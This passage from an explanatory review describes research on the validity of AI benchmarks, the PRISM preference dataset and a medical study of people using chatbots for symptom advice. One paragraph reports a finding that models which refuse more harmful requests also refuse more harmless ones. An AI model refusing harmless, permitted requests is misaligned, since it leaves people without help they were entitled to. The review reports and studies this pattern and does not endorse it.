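There is little sign so far that benchmark makers do this, although some use the ideas behind the checklist. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding legal texts that refer to one another, adopts the review's approach to construct validity and uses its advice on sampling and scope to criticise earlier legal benchmarks.

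*Measuring the Machine* (2026) raises a more basic objection to checklists. It treats validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence, so passing a series of separate checks would not establish validity. The eighth recommendation comes close to this view because it calls for the reasoning that connects the definition, task and metric.

### Public comments and headlines

In the Oxford Internet Institute's November 2025 press release, Bean said that without shared definitions and sound measurement, it is hard to know whether models are "genuinely improving or just appearing to". In the Transformer article, he and his co-authors compared benchmark scores to LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players who finish a sudoku quickly that they are smarter than most chief executives. They called the findings a real problem but were optimistic about fixing it. They wrote that testing became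 much harder when researchers moved from clear tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, to vague ones, such as reasoning.

The article is less careful than the review in places. It says about half of the papers gave no clear definition, but that half includes papers with contested definitions as well as papers with none. It also says real-world applications lag far behind benchmark scores, which the review did not test.

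Some news coverage went further than the review. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* described hundreds of the most widely used tests as deeply flawed, but the team had selected benchmarks by where they were published, not how widely they were used. Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* called models "dumber than you think" and discussed GSM8K at length without mentioning that the review describes it as generally valid. It also repeated Mahdi's comment to NBC News that a child who can add two and five has not shown a mastery of mathematical reasoning.

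The team did not test any models, so the review cannot show that AI is less capable than people think. A poor benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that solves a logic puzzle but breaks a complicated formatting rule may get no credit for the solution. But the researchers encouraged the harsher reading in their own publicity. In the summary on the website of Rocher's group, they wrote that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", a stronger claim than the review supports.

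Scholars have also drawn different conclusions from the figures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) correctly reports that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, then concludes that poor evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites the 16% figure but concludes that scores are still useful evidence if people interpret them carefully. This second conclusion fits the review better, because a lack of evidence that a test is valid does not prove that it is invalid.

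### Attempts to measure validity

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by comparing the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis, and checked whether those meant to measure the same thing rank the models in a similar order.

Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with others that claimed to measure the same thing. But a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark, so these tests may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they claimed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of poor design, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. The scoring method was a better predictor of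 how closely two benchmarks agreed than their stated subject was.

One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Consistent with the second explanation, the models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so an apparent reduction in bias may largely reflect better reasoning. A checklist could prompt BBQ's makers to look for this problem, but they would need models' scores to measure how serious it is.

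Tests of refusal gave a clearer result. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on only one of these tests can be misleading. This supports the advice in the House of Lords evidence to count both kinds of refusal.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate particular abilities from general ability, which may raise a model's scores on almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses this problem. Kearns, the second author of the benchmark review, wrote it alone as a master's thesis under Mahdi's supervision and released it as a paper in February 2026. Bean was not an author or supervisor.

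Kearns starts from a standard model in psychology, x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of a language model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, L is how strongly each ability affects each benchmark, and e is error. If two maths benchmarks are valid, a single ability should affect both strongly and a history quiz less.

With LLMs, this method tends to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects a model's size. Computer scientists use formulas called scaling laws, which predict performance from size but don't account for errors in the benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences abilities, which in turn influence scores, with some error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the combined model no longer produced the dominant ability. It also predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fitting more accurately than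 scaling laws did.

Researchers cannot decide from statistics alone what to call the abilities that such a model identifies. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that they need a theory before they write any questions. For reasoning, the theory would list narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and specify how reasoning relates to other abilities, such as working memory. This is more demanding than the review's first recommendation, because a benchmark can have a precise definition without such a theory. Freiesleben would begin with a theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps its ordinary meaning, but accepts that the abilities of LLMs may be organised differently.

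Two benchmarks can also agree perfectly and still fail to predict what happens when someone uses the model. To find out, researchers have to compare scores with results from real use, but the review's detailed counts show only 23 cases where they did. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, but this figure appears to include 119 cases where the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic.

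## Experiments with people who use the models

Bean has worked on three experiments in which people talked to models or read their conversations. In two, people judged how good the answers were. The third, a human-interaction study in *Nature Medicine*, measured what people achieved with a model's help.

### PRISM and whose preferences count

The 2023 survey of human feedback found that most papers relied on fewer than 100 raters. But for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected 8,011 conversations between them and 21 models. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2024. Bean helped label the data and compare it with earlier datasets.

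Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a model. They then started conversations about anything they liked, about their values and about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Another model, Zephyr, did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations where people could ask about anything.

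Kirk and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. The smaller the group, the more likely it was to choose a model that the wider population liked less. In the American data, groups of 100 white participants chose models that, on average, suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer.

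PRISM is much broader than earlier datasets, although all its participants spoke English and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. It also records only what people liked. A patient may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with their interests.

### Written rules for feedback

Human feedback is expensive, so some developers have a model give feedback instead, guided by written rules called a constitution. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) tested how much the choice of rules matters. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted out medical consultations. One copy played the patient, one played the doctor, one decided when the conversation was over and one criticised the doctor, who then tried again.

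The critic used one of four constitutions. The most detailed was a guide to patient-centred communication. Another covered only empathy, a third stated only that the critic was advising a doctor, and the last contained no guidance. The team asked 215 people to compare pairs of the resulting conversations.

People preferred the conversations produced with the detailed guide for building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. They saw no clear difference in how well the doctor gathered or provided information, and they rated the detailed guide worse than no guidance at making sure the patient understood what to do next. The guide explicitly covered all these skills, so missing rules don't explain the results. Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate empathy by adding sensitive phrases, while exchanging information takes planning and a sense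 of what the other person knows. The study used only two imaginary patients, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the medical study also found serious problems with exchanging information.

### How the medical study worked

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used ten scenarios, written by three doctors, about people who fall ill in everyday life. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

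Participants answered two questions about each scenario. The first asked for the right course of action, or disposition, from five levels: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. The second asked them to name every medical condition they considered relevant. The three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed relevant conditions, and the team combined their lists into an answer key.

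The team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly divided them into four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's openly available Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. These participants did not know which model they were using. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, and the team stopped when every group had produced 600 responses. The team collected data from 21 August to 14 October 2024 and released a preprint in April 2025. The journal published the study in February 2026.

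### Conditions and dispositions

The team also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People who used the same models were much worse at naming relevant conditions and somewhat worse at choosing the right disposition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
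|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

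The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also better at naming the more serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

No model's users differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct disposition. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction, but a large benefit from using a chatbot is unlikely.

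Mahdi told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results on conditions better than those on dispositions, where the models were wrong nearly half the time even with the full text, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people who used it. Another study, which Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai worked on, found the same weakness when it gave scenarios directly to AI models, which underestimated the urgency in 52% of emergencies (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

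### Where the information was lost

Accuracy with GPT-4o fell first in the model's suggestions and then in participants' final answers. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time when a participant described the problem, a drop of 29 points. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers, a further drop of at least 31 points. Even if every correct answer came from GPT-4o, participants used its correct suggestions only about half the time.

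Participants struggled to tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. For example, one person with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about severe stomach pains but did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

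Two people given the haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers, but told the other, who added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

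The difference mattered because a sudden onset is one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding. But a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming even without it, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. In the same article, Bean said that chatbots should ask such follow-up questions so that users do not have to write the perfect message.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Others focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. Some participants made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld information to test the model. Some conversations succeeded, including one in which a participant with the kidney stone scenario corrected Llama 3's misunderstanding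 and reached the right answer. Thirty conversations are enough to show what kinds of failure occur but too few to show how common each kind is.

In a survey afterwards, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, even though their decisions had been no better.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

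Bean and colleagues also tested whether simpler methods could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. If the benchmark could predict the results, people should have done better on the scenarios where their model scored higher on the related questions.

The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Part of the reason may be that some topics had very few questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, which makes those scores unreliable. The comparison is also mostly between topics, and with only three models, the study can't establish whether a model with a higher overall exam score tends to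 help people more.

Simulated users are language models that researchers instruct to play a person. They appeal to researchers as a substitute for volunteers because they are fast and don't drop out. Bean's team had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, well above the human results.

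The simulated patients also behaved far more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right about the disposition or all ten were wrong. Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. Among GPT-4o users, people scored about 3 points higher on disposition in scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. The two groups' scores on conditions were unrelated.

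These simulated patients all used the same prompt and model, so a better simulation might match real people's results more closely. Researchers would still need those results to check this.

### Objections to the study

Bean and colleagues gave participants written scenarios about illness instead of studying people who were ill, to avoid putting patients at risk and to give every group the same problems. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, said in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Bean and colleagues recommend more realistic tests once models succeed at this one.

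It is unclear which way this affects the results. Someone in pain has more reason to be careful and can answer questions the scenario does not cover. But the participants had a written list of symptoms, which a frightened person at home would not have.

Another objection is that the 94.9% figure is an unfair standard, because the models received a complete description written by doctors, and no patient describes an illness so well. The figure does show that the models had the necessary knowledge, as intended, and the comparison with the control group does not depend on it. The team registered that comparison in advance, and added the tests of models alone, the exam questions and the simulated patients later to help explain the results.

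The scoring of conditions is more of a problem. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so anyone who listed more conditions had a better chance. Bean and colleagues reply that participants listed only 1.33 on average, which makes the rule similar to marking a single answer. This is a good defence of the participants' scores, but the models tested alone could still have scored so highly partly because they gave longer lists. If so, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% exaggerates how much knowledge was lost. The disposition scores avoid this problem because everyone chose exactly one option.

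### Newer models and later trials

The most obvious objection is that the models date from 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that it had since retired the version in the study. Citing internal data, it also said that many of its newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes on health questions, and that ChatGPT had become about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether people using them would also do better.

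The control condition is also outdated. Few participants would have seen AI-written summaries in their search results in 2024, but a control group today would find them hard to avoid.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) gives some reason for caution about how well models judge the level of care a patient needs. It compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, asking each whether the patient needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. But these models are now old too, and no patients took part.

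The largest later trial with real symptoms supports Bean's point about follow-up questions. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on the company's Gemini models. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer products do. The other four questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, these four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led chatbot. Their accuracy differed little whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or the model chose them.

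Accuracy here meant that the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. Breda and colleagues did not measure what users concluded from the list or whether they sought the right care. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have done better with a search engine. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in Bean's study largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. That explains only part of the drop, because with GPT-4o at least half of it came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. A better interview would help with the loss before that point, but people would still have to recognise the right answer.

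A Chinese trial came closer to repeating Bean's comparison. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to enrol 6,360 people and have each use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. Participants answered before and after using their tool, so the researchers can measure how much it changed each person's decision. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration, last updated that November, gives no results. The researchers registered the trial after collecting the data. They excluded people who finished in under three minutes with a search engine or under six minutes with DeepSeek, which could favour DeepSeek by removing more of its hasty users.

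Research of this kind is still scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care. Most of their evidence came from people reporting how they used chatbots and what they thought of them, which cannot show whether the advice led to better decisions.

### Press reaction and the case for user testing

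Reuters, in *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), accurately reported the main result, that asking a chatbot did not help people make better decisions than other methods such as an internet search. Bean and colleagues were blunter on the website of Rocher's group, where they wrote that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for identifying conditions, but not for deciding what to do, where the groups did about equally well.

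Some doctors still favour patients using chatbots. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice is much better than nothing, especially when healthcare is expensive and hard to get. Bean's study does not contradict this, because its control group could use the internet, including the health service's free advice, rather than having no advice at all. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School discouraged people from using chatbots to judge emergencies but recommended them for preparing for an appointment or understanding it afterwards. The study did not test those two uses.

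Bean told Riddle that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," and that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. In the university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), he called robust testing key to making use of the technology. Mahdi connected the study to the benchmark review and compared user testing to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass.

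The paper recommends that developers, policymakers and regulators treat tests with human users as a foundation for evaluating medical chatbots before release. Such tests can be quick and inexpensive. Bean's team collected its data in eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. But the study appeared in the journal 16 months after the last response, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model most people would have used.
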